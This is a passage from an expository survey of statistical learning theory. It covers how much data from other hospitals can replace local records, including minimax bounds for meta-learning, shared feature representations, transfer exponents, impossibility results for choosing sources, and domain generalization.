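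A small example in the paper has three features whose averages differ between the hospitals. All three coefficients of the initial model need correcting, but the analyst can calculate the ratio of the corrections, 7 : 3 : −1, without any outcomes from the target hospital. The analyst needs those outcomes only to find one number, the overall size of the correction.

The result also covers changes in how the measurements affect one another and in how strongly the disease affects each measurement. Each kind of change needs its own method, so the analyst has to know which kind occurred. When this is uncertain, the paper proposes fitting a model for each possibility and using a few more local labels to choose among them. The number of extra labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. If the change affects nearly every mechanism, $r$ is close to $d$, and the hospital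 needs about as many labels as it would without outside data.

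## How far can data from many hospitals replace local records?

When the target hospital differs from a source in some unknown way, only local records can reveal the difference. Data from many hospitals indicate how much hospitals usually differ. If a drug has nearly the same effect at fifty hospitals, an analyst can expect something similar at the fifty-first. Researchers call this meta-learning and treat each hospital as one task.

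Lucas and colleagues studied how far any meta-learning algorithm can reduce the need for local records. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of possible hospitals, and let $\theta_Q$ be the target's parameters, such as the coefficients of its risk model. The algorithm receives $n$ records from each of $K$ sources and $m$ from the target, and it produces an estimate $\hat\theta$. The novel-task minimax risk is

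$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\;\sup_{P_1,\dots,P_K,\,Q\,\in\,\mathcal{E}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\|\hat\theta-\theta_Q\|)\big],$$

where $\psi$ converts the distance between estimate and truth into a loss. For squared error, $\psi(\delta)=\delta^2$.

### Guessing which hospital is the new one

The proof starts with $J$ hospitals in random order, whose parameters all lie at least $2\delta$ apart. The first $K$ are the sources and the next one is the target. As with the packings described earlier, an algorithm that estimates the target's parameters also provides a guess at which of the $J$ hospitals is the target, and Fano's inequality limits how often that guess can be right.

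Let $I_{\text{source}}$ and $I_{\text{local}}$ be the information, in bits, that the source records and the local records contain about the target's identity. For a given target, the two sets of records are independent, so together they contain at most $I_{\text{source}}+I_{\text{local}}$. The main theorem is

$$\text{minimax risk}\;\ge\;\psi(\delta)\left(1-\frac{I_{\text{source}}+I_{\text{local}}+1}{\log_2 J}\right).$$

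In this construction, the source records help only to rule out candidates for the target hospital. The target is never one of the sources, so an algorithm that recognises the sources can exclude them.

Elimination is a slow way to learn. Let $D$ now be the largest KL divergence per record, in bits, between any two of the $J$ hospitals. The local records contain at most $mD$ bits. To bound the source information, compare two candidates for the target. The source records differ between the two cases only if the other candidate is among the sources, which has probability $K/(J-1)$, and then only one hospital's $n$ records differ. The source records therefore contain at most $KnD/(J-1)$ bits, and the bound becomes

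$$\psi(\delta)\left(1-\frac{1+\left(\frac{Kn}{J-1}+m\right)D}{\log_2 J}\right).$$

With $J$ possible hospitals, a source record counts for only $1/(J-1)$ as much as a local record from the target hospital. If $J = 64$, for example, 63 source records count as much as one local record.

If the sources leave part of the collection unseen, even perfect knowledge of them leaves $J-K$ candidates, so the bound is at least

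$$\psi(\delta)\,\frac{\log_2(J-K)-mD-1}{\log_2 J}$$

for any $n$. Suppose there are 64 possible hospitals and the algorithm has seen 48 of them. Identifying the target takes 6 bits. The sources narrow the list to 16 candidates, which supplies 2 bits and leaves 4. If the local records supply one more bit ($mD=1$), the bound is $(4-1-1)/6$, or one third of $\psi(\delta)$. Seeing only half of the 64 hospitals would have supplied a single bit.

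### How the number of features enters

For linear regression, Lucas and colleagues let the coefficients be any vector of length at most 1. The number of well-separated vectors of this kind grows at least as fast as $2^d$, and each source record counts for less as the number of candidates grows. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and features on a fixed scale, the bound on the squared error of the coefficients is of order

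$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{2^{-d}nK+m}.$$

Under this formula, 500,000 records from 50 hospitals, 10,000 from each, are equivalent to about 488 local records when there are ten features and about half a local record when there are twenty.

The figure of 488 is the most that the source records could contribute. With ten features there are at least 1,024 candidates, and ruling out 50 of them provides at most 0.07 of the 10 bits needed, however many records each hospital has. The elimination argument therefore gives a bound close to the one for local records alone.

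### Hospitals that vary around an average

Lucas and colleagues also analysed a more favourable model, in which each hospital's coefficients equal an unknown average plus random variation with variance $\tau^2$. The algorithm estimates the average from the sources and then adjusts it to fit the local records. As the number of records per source grows without limit, their upper bound on its squared error approaches the order of

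$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{m+\dfrac{2K}{K+\kappa^2}\cdot\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 if the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, and larger otherwise. Suppose the noise variance is 100 times the variance of a coefficient between hospitals and $\kappa=3$. One source with unlimited records then counts as 20 local records and fifty such sources as 169. No number of sources counts as more than 200.

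Their simulations, which fitted polynomial curves, followed the same pattern. Extra source data reduced the error greatly and extra local data did little when the new task was much noisier than the sources, but extra local data reduced the error by orders of magnitude when the new task had little noise. Adding more source tasks helped most when data were scarce, though the error levelled off above zero. Lucas and colleagues also trained a neural network to fit sine waves with MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task. In that experiment, both kinds of data helped at every noise level until the noise made the task impossible.

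The upper and lower bounds do not match when there are many sources. As source records accumulate but local records remain few, the upper bound stays above zero, while the lower bound for linear regression falls to zero. Lucas and colleagues suspect that their proof technique makes the lower bound too low, and they expect a sharper one is possible.

### The objection that the worst case is unrelated hospitals

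Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2020), in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*, object to the worst-case approach itself. If the set of possible hospitals is rich enough, the hospitals are unrelated in the worst case, and an algorithm that ignores the sources does about as well as the best meta-learner. In their example, the coefficient vectors can have length up to $\rho_0$ instead of 1, which changes the factor $2^{-d}$ to $(2\rho_0)^{-d}$. With ten features and $\rho_0=2$, the 500,000 source records count as about half a local record instead of 488.

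The objection already applies at length 1, because the novel-task minimax risk allows any sources to occur with any target. If the sources are fixed and only the target varies, the source records have the same distribution for every target, so the algorithm could have generated them itself. The worst-case squared error is therefore exactly what it would be with local records alone. *Hedging on the Frontier* (Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for general prediction problems, even when the learner knows every rule's exact error on every source. The paper then assumes that a rule at least as good as another on all the sources is also at least as good on the target. The evidence for this assumption comes from benchmarks of language and vision models, where the assumption holds only approximately.

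Konobeev and colleagues instead derive a lower bound on error that depends on how much hospitals vary. In their linear model, each hospital's coefficients come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known covariance. They prove that any predictor is equivalent to one that first estimates the mean and then combines it with the local records in the best way, so they only need to bound the error in estimating the mean.

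For uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, and coefficients that vary between hospitals with standard deviation $\tau$, the excess risk with unlimited sources is at least

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{m+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

Unlimited outside data are thus worth $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ local records. If hospitals did not vary, outside data could replace local records completely. With a finite number of sources, estimating the mean adds error, which Konobeev and colleagues calculate exactly for maximum likelihood. The table applies their formula to ten features, $\sigma=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and 1,000 records per source.

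| Local records | No sources | 1 source | 5 sources | 50 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |

A single source hospital removes most of the error when there are ten local records, but when there are 1,000, no number of source hospitals removes a tenth of it. With many sources, other algorithms can improve on these numbers only slightly, because the last column is a limit for all algorithms. The lower bound on their error is smaller only in the part that comes from estimating the mean, by a factor of about 26.

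These limits are averages over the hospitals that the normal distribution describes, so they give no guarantee for an unusual hospital. In practice, an analyst must also estimate the covariance. Konobeev and colleagues did this with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating each task's coefficients and estimating their distribution. In simulations with enough tasks, the method's error came close to the limit for a known covariance. They also predicted exam scores at 39 schools using data from up to 100 others. Their method did better than ordinary regression, but only about as well as a simpler method that pulls every coefficient equally towards a shared estimate. They suggest that the features contained little relevant information.

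### A few shared combinations of features

Hospitals may have very different coefficients and still share a structure. Suppose 20 lab values affect the outcome only through two combinations, perhaps one that reflects kidney function and one that reflects inflammation. The combinations are the same at every hospital, but their weights differ. Once the combinations are learned from the source hospitals' data, the target hospital needs local records only to learn its two weights.

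Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, analyse this model with $r$ shared combinations. They estimate the combinations from the source records and then fit the $r$ weights by least squares on the local ones. If the sources are diverse enough, the excess risk is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,r^2}{Kn}+\frac{r}{m},$$

ignoring logarithms, compared with $d/m$ for local records alone. With 20 features, two combinations, 500,000 source records and 100 local ones, this is about 0.02 instead of 0.2. Matching it without outside data would take about 1,000 local records. The factor $2^{-d}$ has disappeared because the assumption excludes unrelated hospitals. The need for local records remains, and Konobeev and colleagues' lower bound also contains a term of order $r/m$ when coefficients vary in only $r$ directions and there are enough local records.

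Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved a lower bound, but it limits how accurately an algorithm can learn the combinations, not how well it predicts at the target. The measure of error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, where a subspace contains every weighted sum of the $r$ combinations. Let $\nu$ measure how strongly the sources, on average, depend on the least represented combination. The squared error is at least of order

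$$\max\!\left(\frac{dr}{Kn},\;\frac{1}{\nu Kn}\right).$$

The quantity $dr$ is roughly the number of values needed to specify the combinations. The proof packs many subspaces together and uses the chi-square divergence to measure how hard they are to distinguish, because the usual version of Fano's method, with KL divergence, gives too weak a rate here. The term with $\nu$ comes from comparing two scenarios that differ only in a combination the sources rarely use. If no source hospital's outcomes depend on kidney function, source records cannot be used to learn how to measure it, and $\nu$ is zero.

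Without an assumption of diversity, more records per hospital may not help much. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) studies models that generate data, such as images, instead of predicting an outcome. It treats sources and target as random draws from one population of tasks. Under this assumption, the leading term from the source data in the error guarantee shrinks with the number of sources $K$ but not with the number of records $n$ from each. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that an earlier guarantee with an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ cannot be improved in general.

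### Small hospitals and rare patterns

Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, found that the way records are spread over hospitals matters too. Let $N=Kn$ be the total number of source records. When the sources depend about equally on all $r$ combinations, the best possible squared error of the subspace is of order

$$\frac{dr}{N}\left(1+\frac{r}{n}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. Splitting the same records among more hospitals makes little difference until each has fewer than about $r$ records. With 100 features, ten combinations and 100,000 records in total, the error is about 0.010 for 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each. It doubles for 10,000 clinics with ten records each, and is six times as high for 50,000 clinics with two each.

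A new hospital's error is $d/m$ with local records alone, and the subspace error plus $r/m$ with outside data. By the same rate, outside data help if $m$ is well below $N/r$, which is 10,000 local records in the example with 100 hospitals. The threshold falls to about 2,000 if the records come from the 50,000 tiny clinics. Niu and colleagues' method could suit hospitals that cannot exchange patient records, because each sends only averages calculated from its own data.

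If one combination matters at only a few hospitals, the rate changes. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, proved that the best squared error for the subspace is then of order

$$\frac{d}{\nu Kn}+\frac{d}{\nu^2Kn^2},$$

with an upper limit of 1. Suppose outcomes at 49 hospitals depend only on kidney function, and outcomes at the fiftieth only on inflammation. Then $\nu=1/50$, and with 20 features and 10,000 records per hospital the error is about 0.002. This is roughly the error from the fiftieth hospital's own records, since the other 490,000 contain no information about inflammation. Earlier guarantees gave 0.1 for this case, as if the other hospitals' records obscured the rare pattern.

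The method must correct a bias to reach this rate. Cai and colleagues start with a separate regression at each hospital, but correlations between features can tilt all the regressions' errors in the same direction. In their two-feature example, where the coefficients are as small as their sampling errors, a correlation of 0.5 in those errors leaves the estimated direction 22.5 degrees off, even with infinitely many hospitals. They remove this bias by rescaling the coefficients so that the average error is equal in all directions.

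Cai and colleagues also proved the first matching upper and lower bounds for yes/no outcomes. These bounds assume normally distributed features and have the same rate as for linear regression. Their results assume that the combinations are exactly the same everywhere and that the analyst knows how many there are. For curves, *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (2024) gives lower bounds that apply to every meta-learning method and depend on both the number of tasks and the number of records per task. When there are many tasks, these bounds match the error of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in two of the three settings studied.

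### When hospitals share the combinations only roughly

An exactly shared structure becomes less plausible as the network grows. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, let each hospital's subspace differ from a central one by up to $h$, measured by the sine of the largest angle. They bound the error of the coefficients themselves, so the result concerns prediction at each hospital and not just recovery of the subspace. When all $K$ hospitals have $n$ records and coefficients of about length 1, the lower bound on the squared error is of order

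$$\min\!\left(\frac{dr}{Kn}+\frac rn+h^2,\;\frac dn\right).$$

With 100 features, five combinations and 50 hospitals with 500 records each, local data alone give an error of 0.20. If the combinations are identical across hospitals, the limit is 0.03. It rises to 0.12 at $h=0.3$ and reaches 0.20 at about $h=0.41$. Above that value, data from the other hospitals no longer help. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors and does not require $h$ as an input.

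Their theory also allows some hospitals to be outliers with arbitrary data. If 5 of the 50 hospitals are outliers and the rest share the combinations exactly, the lower bound stays near 0.03. But the guaranteed upper bounds on error for both of their algorithms rise to 0.20, which is no better than using local data alone.

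## Can an algorithm find out which hospitals' data to use?

In the last example, five unidentified outliers among 50 hospitals canceled the guaranteed benefit of outside data. An analyst who knew which five they were could have left them out. An adaptive algorithm has only the records and must infer from them which hospitals are useful for the target.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, studied this problem for yes/no outcomes under the generous assumption that the same rule is the best predictor at every hospital. No hospital's data favour a wrong rule in the long run, and hospitals differ only in how much their records reveal about the right one. Even so, an adaptive algorithm may gain nothing from a huge number of outside hospitals, even when an analyst who knew which ones to use could learn the best rule almost perfectly.

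### The transfer exponent and the noise exponent

Let $e_P(h)$ and $e_Q(h)$ be the excess risk of rule $h$ at a source and at the target. The source has transfer exponent $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$, every rule in the class satisfies

$$e_Q(h)\;\le\;C\,e_P(h)^{1/\rho}.$$

Suppose the best rule is a cut-off on a lab value and the source hospital rarely treats borderline patients. A cut-off that is too high by $t$ misclassifies a share $t$ of the target's patients but only $t^2$ of the source's. The exponent is then 2, so a rule with an excess risk of 1 per cent at the source can have an excess risk of 10 per cent at the target. The target's records, however, are at least as useful to the source hospital as its own.

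Two hospitals can have very different patient mixes and still have a small transfer exponent. In the earlier referral centre example, the distance $D$ was 0.9 and the standard guarantee was worthless. But the transfer exponent is 1, which means the source's records are as good as local ones up to a constant factor.

The noise exponent $b$ describes how clear-cut the outcomes are. If a patient's risk is exactly 50 per cent, either prediction is wrong half the time, so the choice does not affect the excess risk. When many patients have risks near 50 per cent, a rule can disagree with the best rule $h^*$ about many of them at almost no cost. The exponent limits this disagreement at every hospital:

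$$\Pr[h(x)\neq h^*(x)]\;\le\;C\,e(h)^{b}.$$

Setting $b=0$ imposes no restriction. If the best possible rule is in the class, $b$ is 1 when every patient's risk is at least a fixed distance from 50 per cent, and 1/2 when risks are spread evenly around 50 per cent. With only $m$ local records, the best possible excess risk is of order $m^{-1/(2-b)}$, which ranges from $1/\sqrt m$ at $b=0$ to $1/m$ at $b=1$.

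With one source, the best possible order is

$$\left(n^{1/\rho}+m\right)^{-1/(2-b)}.$$

If $\rho=2$, 10,000 source records count as 100 local ones, and 40,000 count as 200. When $b=1/2$, adding the 10,000 source records to 100 local records lowers the excess risk from about 0.046 to 0.029, ignoring constants.

An adaptive algorithm can achieve this rate when there is only one source. Cohen, Meir and Weinberger (2024), in *Statistical curriculum learning*, found a similar result for estimating a set of averages when the algorithm can also choose where to collect records. Their method uses the source's averages unless they differ from the target's by clearly more than the local sampling error. The resulting estimate may be much more accurate than a local one, but the algorithm cannot determine whether it is. They argue that when there are several sources, an algorithm cannot in general determine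 from samples which is best.

### What an informed analyst would do

Now let there be $K$ sources, and suppose an analyst knows all their exponents. Rank the hospitals from the lowest exponent to the highest, counting the target as a hospital with exponent 1. Let $N_t$ be the number of records at the first $t$ hospitals and $\rho_t$ the exponent of the last of these. When no exponent is below 1, the minimax excess risk is of order

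$$\min_{t}\;N_t^{-1/((2-b)\rho_t)},$$

ignoring logarithms. The proof of the lower bound compares worlds whose best rules differ by $\varepsilon$ in target risk. A source record adds only about $\varepsilon^{\rho(2-b)}$ to the divergence between them, so a source with a high exponent hardly helps to tell them apart.

Suppose there are 200 hospitals with 1,000 records each, of which 20 have exponent 1 and 180 have exponent 2. The data from the 20 close hospitals is as useful as 20,000 local records. By the same formula, the data from all 200 is only as useful as about 450 local records, because the exponent of 2 applies to the whole collection. The analyst should therefore train only on the 20, even though every hospital has the same best rule.

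Pooling records without regard to which hospital they came from can greatly increase error, because every record then counts equally. Suppose the source data include 10,000 patients with a certain finding, and each such patient has a 50.1 per cent chance of deteriorating. At the target hospital the chance is 75 per cent, and the hospital has records of 15 patients with the finding. Predicting the majority outcome among those 15 is right 98 per cent of the time. Predicting the majority outcome in the pooled data is right only 61 per cent of the time, because chance variation among the 10,000 source records can outweigh the 15 target records.

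### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved their impossibility result for $b<1$ and fewer than $2/b-1$ records per source. If there are enough sources, every adaptive algorithm has, on some problem, an expected excess risk of at least a constant times

$$\min\!\left(1,\;m^{-1/(2-b)}\right),$$

which is the order of error from local records alone. On the same problems, an algorithm that also has a ranking of the hospitals by transfer exponent can achieve any excess risk above zero.

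A simplified version of their construction shows why. Each source hospital sends records of five patients with a certain finding, and the target hospital sends none. The analyst wants to know whether most patients with the finding deteriorate, and the answer is the same at every hospital. All of these patients have the more common outcome at 100 informative hospitals, but only 50.001 per cent do at a million noisy ones. Suppose most patients with the finding deteriorate.

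If the analyst pools the five million records, deteriorations should outnumber the other outcomes by about 600. But each record is nearly a coin toss, so this lead has a standard deviation of about 2,200, and the pooled majority is wrong 39 per cent of the time.

Comparing the hospitals works only a little better. An informative hospital always returns five identical outcomes, but about 31,250 noisy hospitals return five deteriorations by chance, and about as many return none. The difference between these two numbers has a standard deviation of 250, which is enough to hide the 100 informative hospitals. When the informative hospitals return five deteriorations, hospitals with none still outnumber hospitals with five about a third of the time. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the source records bear on the answer only through this comparison and the difference between the totals of the two outcomes,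 so a cleverer analysis would not help much. An analyst who could identify a single informative hospital would need only one of its records to find the answer.

With 30 records per hospital, the informative hospitals would stand out, since a million noisy ones would hardly ever produce 30 identical outcomes. Hiding them again would take more than 30 trillion noisy hospitals. When $b$ is above zero, even adding noisy hospitals stops working as the number of records per hospital grows. A hospital can then have patients with near coin-toss outcomes only if it sees them rarely, and more rarely the closer the outcomes are to a coin toss. In the construction, the number of noisy hospitals that return $n$ such patients by chance grows with $K$ only if $n$ is below $2/b-1$. The theorem therefore covers only one or two records per hospital when $b=1/2$, and covers 1,000 only if $b$ is below 0.002.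 Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether larger samples would allow an algorithm to compare and rank the hospitals.

### More records per hospital do not remove the obstacle

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that adaptation can fail however many records each source has. In their construction, the informative hospitals are only somewhat less noisy than the others, so an algorithm can't tell from a hospital's records which kind it is. The target has the same distribution as the informative hospitals but supplies no records. The wrong rule has an excess risk of $(n\sqrt K)^{-1/(2-b)}$ at the target and the informative hospitals, and a much smaller one, $(nK)^{-1/(2-b)}$, at the noisier hospitals. As $n$ grows, the construction uses more hospitals of both kinds and makes them noisier.

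Every adaptive algorithm then has an expected excess risk of at least the order

$$\left(n\sqrt K\right)^{-1/(2-b)}.$$

An analyst who knows which hospitals are informative can replace $\sqrt K$ with the number of informative hospitals, which is larger than $\sqrt K$ by a factor of $n^{nb/(2(2-b))}$. With ten records per hospital and $b=1/2$, this factor is 46.

The proof requires at least $n^{nb/(1-b)}$ sources, a number that grows faster than exponentially in $n$. At $b=1/2$ it is $n^n$, so with ten records per hospital the proof requires ten billion hospitals. The theorem rules out a universal method for finding the useful sources, but it does not show that every method fails on a network of realistic size.

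### What makes adaptation possible

An analyst who can rank the hospitals by transfer exponent can achieve the informed analyst's rate up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the exponents or $b$. The algorithm of Hanneke and Kpotufe pools the records of the first hospital, then of the first two, and so on. At each step it keeps the rules whose error on the pooled records is not clearly higher than the lowest. It then returns any rule that survives every step. The best rule probably survives them all, and any other survivor must have done well on the best selection of hospitals, whichever selection that is.

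The ranking may come from medical knowledge, or from dates if the sources are successive years of one hospital's records. It doesn't have to be entirely correct. If 20 of 200 hospitals are useful, a mistake in the ranking matters only if it moves a hospital across the boundary between those 20 and the other 180.

Without a ranking, plain pooling has a guarantee that depends on $b$. If $t$ of $K$ equally large hospitals have transfer exponent 1, pooling does at least as well, up to constants and logarithms, as

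$$n\,t\left(\frac tK\right)^{1-b}$$

local records. At $b=1$ the last factor disappears and pooling is nearly optimal. The reason is clearest when the measurements fully determine the outcome: a record can then rule out wrong rules but never the right one, so an uninformative hospital does no harm. Pooling also reaches the best rate for any $b$ if a fixed fraction of the hospitals is close. With half of them close, for instance, the last factor is never below one half.

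### Corrupted hospitals

Hospitals controlled by an adversary can do more damage than honest hospitals with uninformative data. Hanneke and Kpotufe cite a theorem by Konstantinov and co-workers that no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than $1/n$, even if no more than half of the hospitals are corrupt. When all the hospitals are honest and at most half are uninformative, this limit does not apply, because pooling still benefits from the total number of records.

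To see how corruption sets a limit, suppose 40 of 200 hospitals are corrupt, each hospital sends 1,000 records, and one patient in 4,000 has a rare condition. About 35 of the 160 honest hospitals will have at least one such patient. The corrupt hospitals can invent about 35 such patients with the opposite outcome, and an analyst cannot tell which group is honest. Adding hospitals in the same proportions does not help, but larger samples from each hospital do, because the condition then appears at more honest hospitals than the corrupt ones can match. Hanneke and Xu note that an algorithm can approach the best possible error as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt.

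### Sources with different parameters

Choosing sources is harder when the hospitals do not share a best predictor. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) study how well an algorithm can estimate $d$ parameters, such as averages or regression coefficients, when each source may differ from the target by an unknown amount. They compare the best adaptive algorithm with an analyst who knows a limit on each source's difference. With one source, the algorithm's error is larger by at most a logarithmic factor, but with two, adaptation can fail.

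The lab value in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose two source hospitals have 10,000 records each, with means of 0 and 2, and the target's mean equals one of these. An analyst who knows which one can combine that source's records with the target's 25 and get a squared error of 0.01. An analyst who doesn't know must use the 25 target records to judge which source matches, and their average has a standard error of 2. The lowest worst-case squared error this analyst can achieve is about 0.8, or 80 times as high. More source records would not help, because they don't show which of the two means is the target's.

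For a fixed number of sources, at least two, Chakraborty and Maity prove that the ratio between the two worst-case errors is of order

$$\max\!\left(\frac{n}{d\,m},\,1\right).$$

The ratio falls as $d$ grows because the informed analyst must also estimate every parameter, whereas choosing between two sources is still a single yes/no decision. The large ratios are also partly due to the informed analyst's low error. An adaptive algorithm can always fall back on the local records. As in the classification problem, an algorithm given a ranking of the sources by closeness can match the informed analyst's error up to a logarithmic factor.

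### Networks of 10 and 200 hospitals

For networks of realistic size, the guarantee for pooling is more useful than the impossibility theorems. The table applies this guarantee to hospitals with 1,000 records each, assuming that one rule is best at all of them. The informative hospitals have transfer exponent 1, and the others may be worthless. The last three columns give the equivalent number of local records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

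| Hospitals | Informative hospitals | Analyst knows which | Pooling, $b=1/2$ | Pooling, $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 320 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100,000 | 71,000 | 50,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 20,000 | 6,300 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 71 | 5 |

With ten hospitals, an algorithm that doesn't know which hospitals' data to use needs at most ten times as many records as one that does. In rate theory, such a factor counts as a constant, so Hanneke and Kpotufe regard cases with few sources as uninformative about the problem. But a tenfold increase matters to a hospital that must collect the records. With 200 hospitals, the loss from pooling all the data is serious if only a few hospitals are informative and outcomes are uncertain.

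Hanneke and Xu analyse an algorithm that, instead of pooling records, examines each hospital separately and keeps the rules that no hospital's records clearly contradict. When $b=0$ and only one hospital is informative, the algorithm's excess risk is of order $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$. In the last row of the table, this is equivalent to about 190 local records instead of 5. An adaptive algorithm can therefore keep much of the value of the best single hospital. It is harder to combine several good hospitals without knowing which they are.

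With 1,000 records from each of 200 hospitals, the stronger impossibility theorem hardly applies, because its condition on the number of sources requires $b$ to be below 0.0008. Even when $b$ is that small, the adaptive and informed rates in the construction differ by a factor of at most $K^{1/8}$, or about 1.9.

A simpler result by Hanneke and Xu does apply to networks of a few hundred hospitals. Suppose one hospital among 257 has 1,000 patients with a finding, each of whom deteriorates with probability 52.6 per cent, while at the other 256 the probability is exactly 50 per cent. An analyst who knows which hospital is informative picks the wrong prediction about 5 per cent of the time. Every adaptive algorithm is wrong at least 14 per cent of the time in one of the two possible worlds. The same holds for larger sample sizes $n$ if the gap between the informative hospital's probability and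 50 per cent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The example shows a loss of accuracy but not a slower rate at which error falls with $n$, because the informed analyst's worst-case error is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

If the hospitals' parameters differ, 200 sources pose a greater problem than ten. When every hospital has as many records as the target, Chakraborty and Maity's lower bound on the penalty for adaptation is of order $K/d$. With ten features, this is 20 for 200 hospitals. For ten hospitals it is only 1, but the best guarantee they prove is 10, so the true penalty is uncertain. A network of either size would gain more from a defensible ranking of its members than from a more elaborate selection algorithm, because a ranking nearly removes the penalty in both settings.

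### The best adaptive rate

Hanneke and Xu leave open what the lowest error is that an adaptive algorithm can guarantee in classification, and which algorithm achieves it. Pooling is nearly the best adaptive method in their main construction, but it fails badly when one hospital's data are clearly informative and many others' are no more informative than coin tosses. They suggest that their hospital-by-hospital algorithm could be a starting point for a better one.

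They also ask how many sources it takes to make adaptation impossible. Pooling is nearly optimal if $K$ grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$, while the known impossibility proofs for $b$ between 0 and 1 require exponentially many sources. Chakraborty and Maity have since determined, up to constants, how much error adaptation adds in parameter estimation with a fixed number of sources. For classification, no later paper appears to have settled either question.

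## How many hospitals and records does a model for unseen hospitals need?

The algorithms in the previous section choose sources for one known target. A research network may instead want to release a single model for hospitals that have sent it no data, including some that haven't opened yet. The model has to work without local retraining. The network then needs to know how many hospitals to recruit and how many records to collect in total.

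### Good on average or good almost everywhere

Suppose the source hospitals are a random sample from a population of hospitals, and the next hospital comes from the same population. The easiest goal is a low average error over that population. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the excess risk of pooling for this goal. For a class of fixed richness, $K$ hospitals and $n$ records from each, it is at most of order

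$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Kn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

The second term accounts for the chance that the sampled hospitals are unrepresentative, so more records per hospital do not reduce it. With 50 hospitals and 1,000 records from each, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 0.14. These terms come from an upper bound on the error, and another method might do better.

In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) argues that each hospital must also supply a minimum number of records, however many hospitals there are. The proof has a gap when the best rule differs between hospitals. One step assumes that a single rule trained on all the records fits them at least as well as a separate rule for each hospital, but separate rules always fit at least as well as the single rule, and in this case they can fit better.

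A low average error can also hide high error at some hospitals. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example with two rules. The first misclassifies 30 per cent of patients at every hospital. The second makes no errors at half of the hospitals and misclassifies 50 per cent of patients at the rest. Pooling the hospitals' data selects the second rule because its average error is 25 per cent, even though it is no better than a coin toss at half of the hospitals.

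Dwork, Hu and Shao ask for a model whose error is at most $\beta$ at all but a small share $\zeta$ of hospitals. They assume that some rule in the class has an error below $\alpha$ at every hospital, where $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, and nothing else about how the hospitals are related.

### The domain shattering dimension

The number of hospitals required depends on how well a rule's error at some hospitals predicts its error at others. Dwork, Hu and Shao measure this with the domain shattering dimension, $G$, which is the size of the largest shattered set of hospitals. A set is shattered if, however it is split into two groups, some rule in the class has error below $\alpha$ at every hospital in the first group and above $\beta$ at every hospital in the second.

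As a small example, suppose the class consists of four cut-offs on a lab value, each of which predicts disease at or above the cut-off. At hospital A, a fifth of the patients are ill with values between 2 and 3, and another fifth are ill with values below 1. At hospital B, a fifth are ill with values between 1 and 2, and another fifth are healthy with values between 3 and 4. Every cut-off classifies all the other patients correctly.

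| Cut-off | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

Let $\alpha$ be 25 per cent and $\beta$ be 35 per cent. All four combinations of success and failure occur, so the two hospitals are shattered and $G$ is 2. A network that has tested its cut-offs only at hospital A cannot tell which of the two that succeeded there will also succeed at B.

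For cut-offs, which have a VC dimension of 1, $G$ can be larger than the VC dimension, but not by much. As the cut-off rises, each patient's prediction changes only once, so the rises and falls in a hospital's error add up to at most 100 percentage points. Each time a hospital switches between success and failure, its error changes by more than $\beta-\alpha$. Producing all $2^k$ combinations of success and failure at $k$ hospitals takes at least $2^k-1$ switches in total. When $\beta-\alpha$ is 10 percentage points, each hospital can switch at most nine times, and a shattered set has at most five hospitals. When it is 1 point, the maximum is nine hospitals.

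Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that the same logarithmic growth holds for every class:

$$G\;\le\;C\,d\,\ln\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Shattering $k$ hospitals takes $2^k$ rules, any two of which differ in error by more than $\beta-\alpha$ at some hospital. About $k/(\beta-\alpha)^2$ patients from each hospital are enough to preserve these differences. The rules must therefore label about $k^2/(\beta-\alpha)^2$ patients in $2^k$ different ways. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ patients in only about $(eN/d)^d$ ways, which limits $k$. Some classes and hospitals reach this order, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

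The dimension $G$ can also be much smaller than $d$. It is zero if every rule in the class has an acceptable error at every hospital. If the hospitals form a few clusters, and each rule's error at a hospital is within $(\beta-\alpha)/2$ of its error at the cluster's central hospital, $G$ is at most the number of clusters.

### How many hospitals to recruit

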